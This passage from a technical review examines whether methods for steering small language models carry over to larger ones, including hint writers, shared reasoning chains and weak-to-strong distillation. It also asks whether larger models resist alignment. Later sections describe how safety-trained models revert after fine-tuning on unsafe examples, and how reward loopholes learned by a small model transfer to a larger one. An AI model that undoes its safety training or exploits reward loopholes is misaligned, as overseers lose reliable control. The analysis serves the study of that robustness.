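| Kalamang translation, similarity | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 → 45.8 | GPT-5 | 46.2 → 47.8 |
| Fixing software, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 → 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 → 26.3 |

The benefit carried over in all three tasks, but unevenly. GPT-5 could already do most of what the translation advisor had learned to teach GPT-4o mini, so it had little to gain. The tax advisor helped the stronger model more than the weaker one, though the test contained only 25 tax profiles. The reduction in steps for Gemini 3 Pro was 17%. The abstract gives it as 24.6%, but that is the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

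The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so the results show transfer to more capable models that are probably larger. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) provide a case where the sizes are known. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read ten of another model's attempts at a set of puzzles and write one prompt for all the puzzles. In training, the other model was gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. After training, the prompt writer read ten attempts by each new model and wrote a prompt for that model.

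| Model receiving the prompt | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (training partner) | +16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −2.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 |

Most of the gain remained with a model six times as large from the same family. It disappeared with Google's Gemma, which is much closer in size to the training partner but belongs to a different family. In this experiment, changing the model family reduced the gain more than increasing the model's size did. The prompts may have corrected reasoning habits that the two gpt-oss models share and Gemma does not.

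### Two models that share one chain of reasoning

In *RLPE* and *How to Train Your Advisor*, the guided model was usually more capable than the hint writer even during training. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Allspark*, kept everything small until the test. Their system trains one copy of a small model, the teacher, alongside a second, frozen copy of the same model. The two take turns writing a single chain of reasoning:

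1. The frozen copy reads the problem and writes the first short passage, of at most 128 tokens in the smaller experiment.
2. The teacher reads everything so far and continues for up to 256 tokens.
3. The frozen copy continues from there, and they alternate until one of them ends the reasoning or they reach a limit.
4. The frozen copy writes the final answer, which earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
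5. Reinforcement learning uses this reward to update the teacher, counting only the reasoning tokens that the teacher wrote.

For the test, a larger frozen model replaces the frozen copy. The larger model wrote nothing during training, so this directly tests whether the controller transfers across model sizes. A passage from the teacher is valuable if it makes a correct answer more likely after the other model continues. In Q-function terms, the passage's value depends on which model continues it, and training measures that value only with the small model.

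In the smaller experiment, the teacher was Qwen3 1.7B and the larger partner was Qwen3 4B. Each score comes from one attempt at each of 128 problems.

| Frozen model that writes the answer | Teacher | Mathematics | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 81.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Trained in alternation | 89.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | Untrained | 93.0% | 79.7% |
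| Qwen3 4B | Trained to solve problems alone | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | Trained in alternation | 96.1% | 82.8% |

With the larger partner, the trained teacher led to one fewer correct answer in mathematics and two more in reasoning, differences far too small to distinguish from chance. Liang and colleagues describe the results as roughly neutral for mathematics and positive for reasoning, which overstates a gain of two answers. They also used these problems to choose which version of the teacher to keep, and they trained only one teacher by each method.

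Ordinary reinforcement learning made the teacher trained to solve problems alone much better at mathematics, but pairing it with the larger model lowered that model's accuracy by seven percentage points. As with GPT-4o mini's instructions, skill at a task did not make a model good at guiding another one.

### The cost of a weaker partner

The second experiment used much larger models from Thinking Machines Lab. The teacher was Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them for each token. The larger model, Inkling, has 975 billion and uses 41 billion. The task was ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Fifteen percent of the reward depended on the share of correct cells, and later in training a penalty discouraged long reasoning.

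Halfway through training, Liang and colleagues compared trained and untrained teachers on 96 puzzles, with one attempt at each.

| Frozen model that writes the answer | Alone | With untrained teacher | With trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 60.4% | 60.4% | 70.8% |
| Inkling | 75.0% | 66.7% | 76.0% |

Inkling solved only one more puzzle with the trained teacher than it did alone. It solved eight fewer when the untrained teacher, a weaker model, wrote part of the reasoning, and training the teacher raised the total by nine. The untrained teacher did not lower Inkling-Small's total, and training raised it by ten. Training the teacher increased the log-odds of a solution by 0.46 with both partners, so what the teacher learned may have carried over in full. However, the margin of error on each gain is about ±0.6, and the comparison that matters to a user is with Inkling alone.

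The final teacher did somewhat better. The best score across four settings for the amount of reasoning, with three attempts per puzzle, was 81.6% for the pair and 78.1% for Inkling alone. The difference is ten attempts out of 288, so it could still be chance. With both models at the same setting, the pair cost 1.4 to 1.8 times as much per attempt. This stage has no untrained teacher for comparison.

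A larger partner can also copy the teacher's mistakes. In one coding problem, the program had to spell out numbers from 0 to 99. Qwen3 4B solved it alone. In the shared version, the teacher wrote a list of the tens that began with an empty entry, and the larger model counted positions as though "twenty" came first, so the program printed "eighty-nine" for 99. Liang and colleagues publish no overall accuracy for the 128 coding problems in the test set.

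Another reason for smaller gains is the choice of training problems. In the Qwen experiment, Liang and colleagues kept a problem only if the small model solved it in one to seven of eight attempts. Problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model solves only some of the time are often easy for a 4-billion-parameter model, so the teacher may seldom practise writing hints that would help the larger model.

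### Partners from other families

Liang and colleagues also paired the Inkling-Small teacher with models from two other companies. Because the models exchange ordinary text, they can divide it into tokens in different ways. The gains were larger than with Inkling:

| Partner | Parameters, total and used per token | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion, 32 billion | +11.5 |
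| Nemotron 3 Ultra, medium reasoning | 550 billion, 55 billion | +17.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, full reasoning | 550 billion, 55 billion | +5.2 |

This looks like the opposite of the result in *RLPE*, where the benefit mostly stayed within one family, but the comparison favours the pairs. If a pair reaches its reasoning limit, the program ends the reasoning and prompts the larger model for an answer. A model working alone has to stop and answer without this help. A model that often runs out of space would therefore score higher in a pair even if the teacher contributed nothing useful. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they are comparing complete procedures. They did not test these partners with an untrained teacher, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from training.

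Unlike a keyword list or an instruction in the prompt, the method also needs access to the larger model's reasoning while it is in progress.

### Correct answers and chosen events

These experiments reward correct answers, preferred replies, fewer steps or similarity to a reference. Most of the hints supply something the user doesn't know, such as how to calculate a tax bill. If a prompt already asks for a story that ends with a wedding, a useful hint would suggest what should happen in the next scene to make the wedding follow naturally, since repeating the request adds nothing, but none of these systems learned to write such hints.

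The nearest case is a task in which Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor to learn how long each of five named users wanted a review to be. If the preferred length is P and the actual length is L, the reward is

1 / ( 1 + |L − P| / P )

A twelve-word review for a user who wants ten words earns a reward of 1/1.2, or 0.83. The advisor trained with GPT-4o mini raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average reward from 0.43 to 0.84. If every review missed its target length by the same proportion, that error would have fallen from about 130% to 20%. The advisor's control over review length therefore carried over to another company's model. But a target length takes only a few words to state, and the advisor mainly learned which length each user preferred.

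Software repairs and bookings made with tools come closer to a goal event because they take many steps and end in a state that a program can check, but they don't depend on persuading anyone. In the dialogues that T5 guided, the users' lines came from recordings and stayed the same whatever ChatGPT replied, so the 82% success rate doesn't show that hints can lead a person to a decision.

Rare events would also be hard to train on with a small partner. Under the rule requiring one to seven successes in eight attempts, a story opening that reaches the goal 17% of the time would have about a 77% chance of passing. That chance would fall to 8% at a goal rate of 1%, and to less than 1% at a goal rate of 0.1%. Asking for the event in the prompt would make successes more common and training easier, but would leave less for the hints to improve.

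## Training a larger model on what a smaller one learned

A trained hint writer has to run alongside the larger model on every task. Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD), a method from Feng and colleagues, uses the small model only during training. It rewards each token the larger model writes based on how reinforcement learning changed the small model.

The simpler alternative is to imitate the small model through on-policy distillation. The larger model writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward those of the trained small model. This copies the small model's weaknesses too, so it makes most sense when the small model is the better of the two. Direct-OPD is meant to transfer only what reinforcement learning changed in the small model.

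### Reading a reward from two versions of a model

Write π₀ for the small model before reinforcement learning and π₁ for the same model afterwards. If π₁ is the KL-penalised optimum for a reward r with penalty β, the formula for that optimum gives, for any prompt x and text y,

log( π₁(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The log-ratio is therefore the reward, apart from an unknown scale and a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect training. For a small story model with a goal rate of 17% and β = 0.5, the log-ratio would be 1.26 for stories that reach the wedding and −0.74 for the rest. The difference is 1/β, or 2, and it would be the same for any other opening.

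The formula assumes that the small model has come close to the optimum for the reward the researchers used. Every trained model is the exact optimum for some reward, namely its own log-ratio with β = 1, but that reward may differ from the one used in training. If training stopped early, or changed the probabilities of some tokens by accident, the log-ratio will include those faults.

Feng and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs don't meet the assumption, because they set the KL penalty β to zero, and the formula requires it to be positive. Their log-ratio still reflects what training changed, but it may be only a rough guide to the original reward. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the same log-ratio in *Waypoint-OPD* and state that they do not assume training reached the optimum. Support for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

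### Rewards for single tokens

The log-ratio for a whole text is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. The reward for token v after the text so far, s, is

δ(s, v) = log π₁(v | s) − log π₀(v | s)

Suppose that halfway through a mathematics problem there are only two plausible next tokens, "Check" and "So".

| | "Check" | "So" |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 20% | 80% |
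| Small model after it | 50% | 50% |
| Reward δ | log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 | log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 |
| Larger model at the start | 70% | 30% |
| Larger model after ideal imitation | 50% | 50% |
| Larger model after ideal transfer | 90% | 10% |

Reinforcement learning multiplied the small model's odds of "Check" by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. Ideal transfer would multiply the larger model's odds by the same factor, from 7:3 to 28:3. Imitating the trained small model would instead lower the larger model's odds, because the larger model already chose "Check" more often than the trained small model does.

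The last row assumes a KL penalty of strength α = 1 on the larger model, measured from that model's own starting point. In general, training multiplies the odds by 4 to the power 1/α, so at α = 2 the odds only double and "Check" ends at 82%.

If the small model really were at its optimum, these token rewards would also deal with the sparse reward. Let E(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the small model, before reinforcement learning, might finish the text from s. The optimum then gives

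δ(s, v) = log E(s followed by v) − log E(s)

This has the form of potential-based shaping, with log E as the potential. In the wedding example at β = 0.5, a token that raises the chance of a wedding from 17% to 40% gets a reward of 0.53, and one that lowers it from 17% to 5% gets −0.46. But these chances come from the small model, and a larger model might continue the same passage differently, as with the shared reasoning in *Allspark*.

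### Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning

The 90% in the table doesn't require any training of the larger model. A program can run all three models at every token, add the small pair's difference to the larger model's scores, and sample from the result. Mitchell and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a form of emulated fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues developed a similar method, proxy tuning, in 2024. In the notation of Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, the next-token probabilities are

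softmax( z + a · (z⁺ − z⁻) )

where z holds the larger model's raw scores, z⁺ and z⁻ hold those of the small model after and before training, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. With a = 1/α, this is the ideal result of Direct-OPD at a single token. The larger model's weights stay fixed, so proxy tuning is a transfer of the controller. Its drawback is that every token requires two extra models.

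Yu and colleagues train the larger model toward these probabilities, which removes the extra models and transfers the learned change to the larger model. The log-ratio has also been useful in the usual direction, from large models to small ones. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports better results when the large teacher is compared with its own version from before reinforcement learning.

### The training steps

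Direct-OPD trains the larger model as follows:

1. The larger model writes four answers to each problem, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer.
2. At every position, the program takes the 16 next tokens to which the larger model gives the highest probability.
3. Both versions of the small model give their probabilities for these tokens, and the program computes δ for each.
4. The update pushes each token's log-probability up or down in proportion to δ times the larger model's own probability for that token.
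5. A KL penalty of strength α holds the larger model near its starting point.

Training the larger model does not require checking answers. The correct solutions influenced the small model's training, and that influence reaches the larger model only through δ. Using all 16 candidates also makes the updates less noisy than using only the token the model sampled.

Each token receives only its own δ. An exact treatment of the whole text would also count the δ values of later tokens, but Feng and colleagues drop these to simplify the update.

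They also had to choose α without knowing β. A small model trained with a weak penalty will have moved far and will produce large values of δ, so an α that suits one pair may be too weak for another. They therefore adjust α during training. It rises by 1% when the average reward in a batch, weighted by the larger model's probabilities, is positive, and falls by 1% when that average is negative. α stays between 0.5 and 2.5, and doubling it takes about 70 steps in the same direction, out of 300 in a typical run.

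### Results on competition mathematics

The test problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a yearly contest in which every answer is a whole number. Each score is the average over 32 attempts per problem. The first small pair was R1-Distill-1.5B, a reasoning model released by DeepSeek, and JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning. The models in the second pair, Nemotron and QuestA, also have 1.5 billion parameters each but were trained on different data with a different procedure.

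| Small pair | Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | The small model itself | 28.5% → 51.3% | 24.0% → 37.5% |
| JustRL | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
| JustRL | Qwen3-4B | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |
| JustRL | R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| QuestA | The small model itself | 61.8% → 72.5% | 49.5% → 62.3% |
| QuestA | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% → 59.0% | 36.8% → 43.1% |
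| QuestA | R1-Distill-7B | 56.3% → 61.2% | 39.5% → 44.0% |

The most important rows are Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-7B with the JustRL pair, because both models already outscored JustRL-1.5B, the trained version of the small model. Imitating JustRL-1.5B lowered R1-Distill-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 56.7% to about 50%, while transferring the change that training made to the small model raised it to 63.1%. The QuestA pair is a weaker test because its trained version outscored both of the models it helped to train, so imitation might have worked there too.

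Evaluation noise doesn't seem to explain the gains. The untrained R1-Distill-7B scored 56.7% and 56.3% in two evaluations on the 2024 problems, and 40.5% and 39.5% on the 2025 ones. But each year's contest has only 30 problems, and the published scores don't show how much the gains would vary if the training were repeated.

In log-odds, the three models trained with the JustRL pair gained only about a quarter to a half as much as the small model had. The setting of α may account for some of the shortfall, because for a single problem, ideal transfer would pass on the whole gain at α = 1 and half of it at α = 2.

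### The cost compared with direct training

Feng and colleagues ran 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B, which took about 160 hours on 32 A100 graphics processors. The same number of steps on R1-Distill-7B took about 320 hours. Transferring what the small model learned to the larger one added about 4 hours on 8 processors. Training the small model and then transferring used about 5,150 processor-hours, compared with about 10,240 for training the larger model directly.

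They saved the small model at five points and transferred the change from each. On AIME 2025, the transfers from step 600 onward gave the 7B model a higher score than direct training had reached in a comparable time. The transfer from step 300 was weaker. In a second comparison, training Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps and transferring the change brought Qwen3-4B to 63.5%, the same score it reached when trained directly.

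Both sizes of R1-Distill used the same learning rate and batch size, which may not have been best for both. Better settings might have helped the 7B model more. The comparison shows that transfer can be quicker, based on one run of each kind under one set of conditions.

In *Proxy OPD*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently developed nearly the same method but found a much smaller saving. Transfer from a 4B to an 8B model took about 15% as long as 400 steps of direct training on the 8B model. After counting 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning on the 4B model, they project a time saving of about 15% if four larger models reuse the result. This implies that the small model's run took about 2.8 times as long as one direct run, so with only one larger model to train, their method would take almost three times as long as direct training.

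Training the small model for fewer steps shortens the total training time. The main experiment used 500 steps, which would bring the total for one larger model down to about 1.3 times the direct run if every step took equally long. It also produced a higher average mathematics score, 47.5% compared with 44.5% for 400 direct steps. Using a 1.7B model as the small model gave only 36.6%. The saving therefore depends on how long the small model trains, how many models reuse its result, and how small it is.

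### Where the small model's signal breaks down

The log-ratio is most reliable for text similar to what the small model wrote during training. Suppose the small model gave a token a probability of 1 in 100,000 before reinforcement learning and 1 in 10,000 afterwards. The reward for that token is log 10, or 2.3, two and a half times the reward for "Check" in the earlier example. But the small model hardly ever wrote the token during training, so there was little evidence of whether it helps. If the larger model gives the token a substantial probability, it receives a large reward based on almost no evidence.

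Long answers probably make this worse, because the larger model's text can drift further from anything the small pair would write. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with answer limits of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. After 40 steps, its average score over the two years had risen from about 42.6% to 48.8% with the shortest limit and 45.6% with the longest. The longest limit moved the model further toward the tokens favoured by the small model's training, but the extra movement did not help it solve problems. Training on short answers was enough to change how the model wrote well past the limit, and on fixed answers of around 16,000 tokens, the difference from the untrained model lasted to the end.

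The KL penalty controls how far the larger model can drift. If it is too weak, the model reaches text where the ratio is not very informative, and if it is too strong, the model can't follow the signal. The best fixed setting differed between pairs, and a higher average reward sometimes came with a lower score on the problems. Fu and colleagues also found that the best penalty depended on the pair. For an 8B model, it was about 1.08 when paired with a 4B model and 1.57 when paired with a 1.7B model. At 1.57, the ideal larger model applies only 64% of the small model's change in log-probability.

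Without the penalty, training would have no natural place to stop. In imitation, the reward shrinks to zero as the two models come to agree. But δ for a given token after a given text doesn't depend on the larger model, so it pushes in the same direction however far that model has moved. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using δ only where it points the same way as imitation. That suits the paper's experiments, in which the teachers were larger than the students. But in the two-token example, the same rule would block the useful move from 70% to 90%, because imitation points the other way.

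Hou and colleagues tried to detect unreliable changes in the small model by saving it at the start, middle and end of reinforcement learning. They ignored the overall change in preferences among candidate tokens where the second half of training had shifted them in the opposite direction from the first. Elsewhere, they gave the change more weight the better the two halves agreed. The complete method beat Direct-OPD by 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 to 2.7 in programming.

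### Tests by other groups

Hou and colleagues also provide the best independent test of Direct-OPD. They reran it on larger models than Feng and colleagues had used and compared it with plain imitation. Fu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues each compared imitation with their own version of transfer. The scores below are averages over competition mathematics problems. The sets of problems differ between studies, so scores should only be compared within a study.

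| Study | Small → larger model | Trained small model | Larger model at the start | Imitation | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 4B → 8B | 56.1% | 26.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| Hou and colleagues | 4B → 14B | 56.1% | 27.3% | 56.2% | 57.6% |
| Hou and colleagues | 4B → 30B | 56.1% | 28.0% | 51.2% | 56.0% |
| Fu and colleagues | 1.7B → 8B | 25.5% | 17.3% | 28.3% | 36.6% |
| Fu and colleagues | 4B → 8B | 46.5% | 17.3% | 43.6% | 47.5% |
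| Yu and colleagues | 4B → 8B | 48.8% | 17.0% | 46.5% | 51.8% |

Transfer beat imitation every time. It also did better in all six equivalent programming comparisons, by 2 to 7 percentage points. In instruction following, Fu and colleagues found that transfer did better from the 4B model (56.3% compared with 54.3%), but imitation did better from the 1.7B model (47.7% compared with 45.1%).

In all of these tests, the trained small model started well ahead of the larger one, so imitating it could also help. The tests support the claim that the change training made to the small model is a better signal than the finished model. They do not test the harder case, in which the larger model starts ahead and imitation makes it worse. For reinforcement learning, the evidence for that case still comes from Feng and colleagues' results with two models.

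Hou and colleagues' results give some idea of how transfer depends on size. In mathematics, Direct-OPD passed on roughly 90% of the small model's gain in log-odds to each of the three larger models. In programming, the share fell from 54% at 8 billion parameters to 34% at 30 billion. The 30B model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it is a smaller step up in size than its total parameter count suggests.

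Fu and colleagues asked whether a small model learns what a larger one would learn if trained directly. They trained an 8B model for 400 steps and recorded how its probability changed for each token in 2,048 answers. They compared these changes with the rewards from a 1.7B pair. The median correlation within an answer was 0.64 for the small model's change and 0.47 for the imitation signal. When they compared only the ranking of tokens, the figures fell to 0.32 and 0.29. The small model's changes seem to match the larger one's mostly on a few tokens whose probabilities changed a lot, and much less on the rest.

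### Which changes transfer, and to which models

*Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Proxy OPD*, varied both the small pair and the model that learned from it. Transferring the change in a 1.7B model raised mathematics scores by 16.1 percentage points in another copy of that model, 13.7 in a 4B model and 9.8 in an 8B model. Transferring the change in a 4B model raised scores by about 27 points in both the 4B and the 8B model. An 8B model's gain may therefore depend more on the quality of the small model's training than on the gap in size.

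Changing the model family did more harm. Pairs from the Qwen3 family moved the scores of Qwen2.5 models by −2.5 to +2.7 points. In one failure, the model improved on its training problems but its score on new ones stayed near zero. In the opposite direction, a trained model built on Qwen2.5-7B raised Qwen3-8B's score by 32 points.

Wu and colleagues partly fixed the failed transfers by comparing the trained Qwen3-4B with an untrained Qwen2.5-3B instead of its own earlier version. The Qwen2.5 models then gained 2 to 7 points. But this change makes the method more like imitation. If the comparison model were identical to the larger model's starting point, the two would cancel and the target would be the trained small model itself. That is fine when the small model is far better, as it was here, but it would bring back the original problem for a larger model that starts ahead.

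Studies agree less about the effect of differences that come from size alone. Wu and colleagues used the difference between untrained 4B and 1.7B models to train an 8B model, which gained only 3.4 points in mathematics. Yu and colleagues did the same with 4B and 0.6B models and gained 6.0 points. The wider gap between the two small models might explain the better result. Both gains are much smaller than the 27 to 35 points reached in the same two studies using the difference between a 4B model before and after reinforcement learning.

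### Transferring a goal for a story or conversation

Feng and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on math problems with checkable answers. Later work extended the evidence to models of 30 billion parameters, and to programming and instruction-following. None of these experiments trained a small model to reach a specified event in a story or conversation and then transferred the change to a larger one.

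The method itself doesn't require a checkable answer, because the larger model learns only from the two small ones. A researcher could train a small model to end its stories in a wedding, then use the log-ratio to train a larger model that writes better prose. A short story would fit within the 2,000 tokens that worked best in mathematics. But the small model would have to reach weddings often enough to learn from them, and the larger model's scenes would have to be similar enough to the small model's for the ratio to be useful. In a conversation, the small model would have learned its strategy with a particular kind of partner, such as a simulated donor, and the larger model would learn a strategy shaped by that partner.

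Loopholes in the small model's reward would transfer too. If the small model had learned from a verb-based reward to write "She refused to marry him", the log-ratio would reward the larger model for the same sentence. If the small model had repeated one wedding scene in every story, the log-ratio would favour the words of that scene, and only the KL penalty would discourage the larger model from copying it.

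## Whether larger models are harder to change

If size itself made a pretrained model resist change, every method of control would become less useful as models grew. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in experiments where larger models lost a trained behaviour faster when later training opposed it. But a behaviour that is easy to remove isn't necessarily hard to teach, and neither property determines whether a model will write about a wedding when a prompt asks for one.

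### Learning, persistence and instruction following

"Hard to control" can refer to three quantities, all of which can be expressed as changes in log-odds:

- *Ease of learning* is how much the goal rate rises with a given amount of training.
- *Persistence* is how much of that rise survives later training for something else.
- *Instruction following* is how much the goal rate rises when the prompt asks for the goal event and the weights stay the same.

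Suppose a model ends 10% of its stories in a wedding. Asking for a wedding raises the rate to 60%, a gain of 2.6 in log-odds. Training the model on 1,000 wedding stories instead raises the rate to 90% without the request, a gain of 4.4. Further training on 200 stories that end in divorce then lowers it to 30%, a loss of 3.0. A larger model could gain more from both the request and the first round of training, and still lose more in the second.

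### Elasticity and the compression argument

Ji and colleagues call the tendency to revert *elasticity*. A pretrained model that has been trained on another dataset, for example to make it safe, is elastic if a simple procedure with a far smaller dataset can bring its behaviour back to within a fixed distance of where it started. Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into *resistance*, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and *rebound*, its tendency to return faster when training has moved it further.

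Their explanation treats a language model as a program for compressing text:

1. A text to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a text with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits. Training makes the training texts more probable and therefore shortens their codes.
2. A finite model can't represent every possible text exactly. The theory arranges texts as branches of a tree and assumes that a larger model represents the tree to a greater depth.
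3. The pretraining data, the alignment data and any later data form one collection, which the model compresses together. Each dataset counts in proportion to its size.
4. Adding a little of the later data changes how well the model fits the two earlier datasets. If the pretraining set is k times as large as the alignment set, the fit to the alignment set changes about k times as fast.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further. TinyLlama, one of the models they tested, was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If 10,000 alignment examples contain 300 tokens each, they total 3 million tokens, and k, the ratio of pretraining tokens to alignment tokens, is one million.

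The argument's third step has a serious gap, because real training uses the datasets one after another. If only their sizes mattered, 3 million tokens among 3 trillion would hardly affect the model, yet the models in these experiments changed after a few thousand examples.

The signs in the theorem are also a problem. Its measure of fit is a constant minus the code length, so it rises when compression improves. In the theorem, the measure rises for both earlier datasets, which would mean that the later data improves the fit to both. But Ji and colleagues interpret the rise as a loss of fit. The factor of k gives only the relative speed of the changes, so it doesn't settle which interpretation is right.

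The theory predicts a stronger rebound when the pretraining set is larger relative to the alignment set, but its result doesn't include the number of parameters. The claim that larger models rebound more therefore rests on experiments.

### Training forward and back

To test resistance to change, Ji and colleagues trained a model on one pass through a dataset and saved a copy after each third. They collected each copy's answers to new prompts, then trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers (forward) and the later copy on the earlier one's answers (backward). Backward training gave a lower training loss than forward training in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. In one comparison with Llama 2 7B, the loss was 0.159 for backward training and 0.202 for forward training.

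A lower loss may just mean that the earlier version's answers are easier for any model to predict. Training a third model on both sets of answers would test this. The results also give no sign that resistance grows with size. Averaged over the nine comparisons for each model, the gap between the two directions was 0.024 for Llama 2 7B and 0.022 for Llama 2 13B.

The rebound experiments used two tasks. In one, the model continued film reviews from their first few tokens, and a classifier measured the share of positive continuations. In the other, it answered prompts from a safety dataset, and another model scored how safe the answers were. The first round of training used 1,000 to 10,000 positive or safe examples, and the second used 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models trained on more positive or safe examples began the second round with higher scores, but their scores fell faster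 before the decline levelled off.

Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models declined faster at first and more slowly later. They found the same pattern when TinyLlama's pretraining data increased from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens and from 2 to 3 trillion. A model with 72 billion parameters also reverted, but they use this result only to show that the effect exists at that size. They show the speed of reversion as curves, without numerical rates, so it is hard to say how much faster a 7-billion-parameter model reverts than a smaller one.

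### Faster return or faster learning

Fine-tuning on negative reviews teaches a model to write them as well as undoing its earlier training. If larger models learn more from each example, they will turn negative faster even without any pull toward their pretrained behaviour, and they will level off sooner because they have less left to learn. The size trend would then be evidence that larger models are easier to change.

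One of Ji and colleagues' own checks fits this explanation. When they trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second, larger models again changed faster in the second round. They did not train untouched pretrained models of each size on the same negative reviews, a control that would help separate the explanations. If the 7-billion-parameter model also learned the negative style faster than smaller models in that control, the size trend could be explained without a special tendency to revert.

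These results date from 2024 and come from models that are now several generations old. No one seems to have independently replicated the size trend. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) restates it and extends the theory to individual training examples, proposing that those furthest from the model's current predictions do the most to make it revert. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) finds that longer pretraining can make a model less adaptable, especially when the new task differs from the pretraining data. Since pretraining length can affect adaptability separately from the number of parameters, a fair test of size would need models pretrained on equal amounts of data.

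Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) explain rebound differently in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They track the probability p that a model's output belongs to a chosen set. If the set contains every text that reaches the goal, p is the goal rate. In their formula, the effect of a small change in the next-token scores on p is proportional to p(1 − p). The same change in scores therefore moves a goal rate of 50% about 25 times as far as one of 1%, though the two shifts are equal in log-odds.

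Under supervised fine-tuning, the formula has one term for the pull of the new data and another for the rebound. In its simplest version, the rebound is

−p · Σ a² + (1 − p) · Σ b²

where the a's are the probabilities of each next token in successful texts and the b's are the same for unsuccessful ones. Suppose p is 90% and each kind of text has ten equally likely next tokens. The rebound is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. If training has narrowed the successful texts to two equally likely tokens, it is −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.44, more than five times as strong. A model that has learned to repeat one wedding scene should therefore lose the habit faster than one that writes many kinds of wedding.

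This force disappears at p = 50% when both kinds of text are equally varied, whatever the model's goal rate was after pretraining, so it is not specifically a pull toward pretraining. Huang and colleagues also found that a model relearns a lost behaviour faster than it first learned it, in tests on safety, sentiment and harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training. If later training had restored the pretrained model, relearning should have taken as long as the first round of learning.

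### Why elasticity doesn't explain a low goal rate

The rebound experiments measure persistence, because they start with a model that has already learned the behaviour. The low goal rate of GPT2-RS came from its only round of reinforcement learning, with no later training to undo it. GPT2-RS is also less than a quarter the size of the smallest Qwen model in the size comparison, so if elasticity grows with size, it should be fairly weak in GPT2-RS.

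Ji and colleagues measured resistance by comparing two directions of training between versions of a model that had already been fine-tuned. Resistance sounds more relevant, since a model that resists training would end with a low goal rate, but they didn't measure how much reinforcement learning it takes to teach a pretrained model something new, or how that amount depends on size.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

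Another way to study how readily a model changes is to compare its weights before and after training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* for seven algorithms and ten models, most of them published. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

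The seven algorithms include PPO, GRPO, DPO and KTO, which, like DPO, can learn from a fixed set of rated outputs. The share of unchanged weights depends on the tolerance:

| Model | Algorithm | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
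| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |

The two Tulu models are the best comparison of sizes here. Training changed a smaller share of the weights in the larger model (4.8% of 70 billion) but more weights in total, about 3.4 billion compared with 1.5 billion in the smaller model. These numbers don't show which model was harder to train. Differences in training settings could also affect the comparison, since a smaller learning rate leaves more weights unchanged.

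The changes were spread across nearly all layers and were close to *full rank*, meaning that the change to each weight matrix could not be reduced to a few directions. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small share of changed weights mainly to training on text similar to what the model already writes. Supervised training on the model's own successful answers left 91% of the weights unchanged in one case, whereas DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and the limit on gradient size made almost no difference.

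### Why few changed weights do not mean easy control

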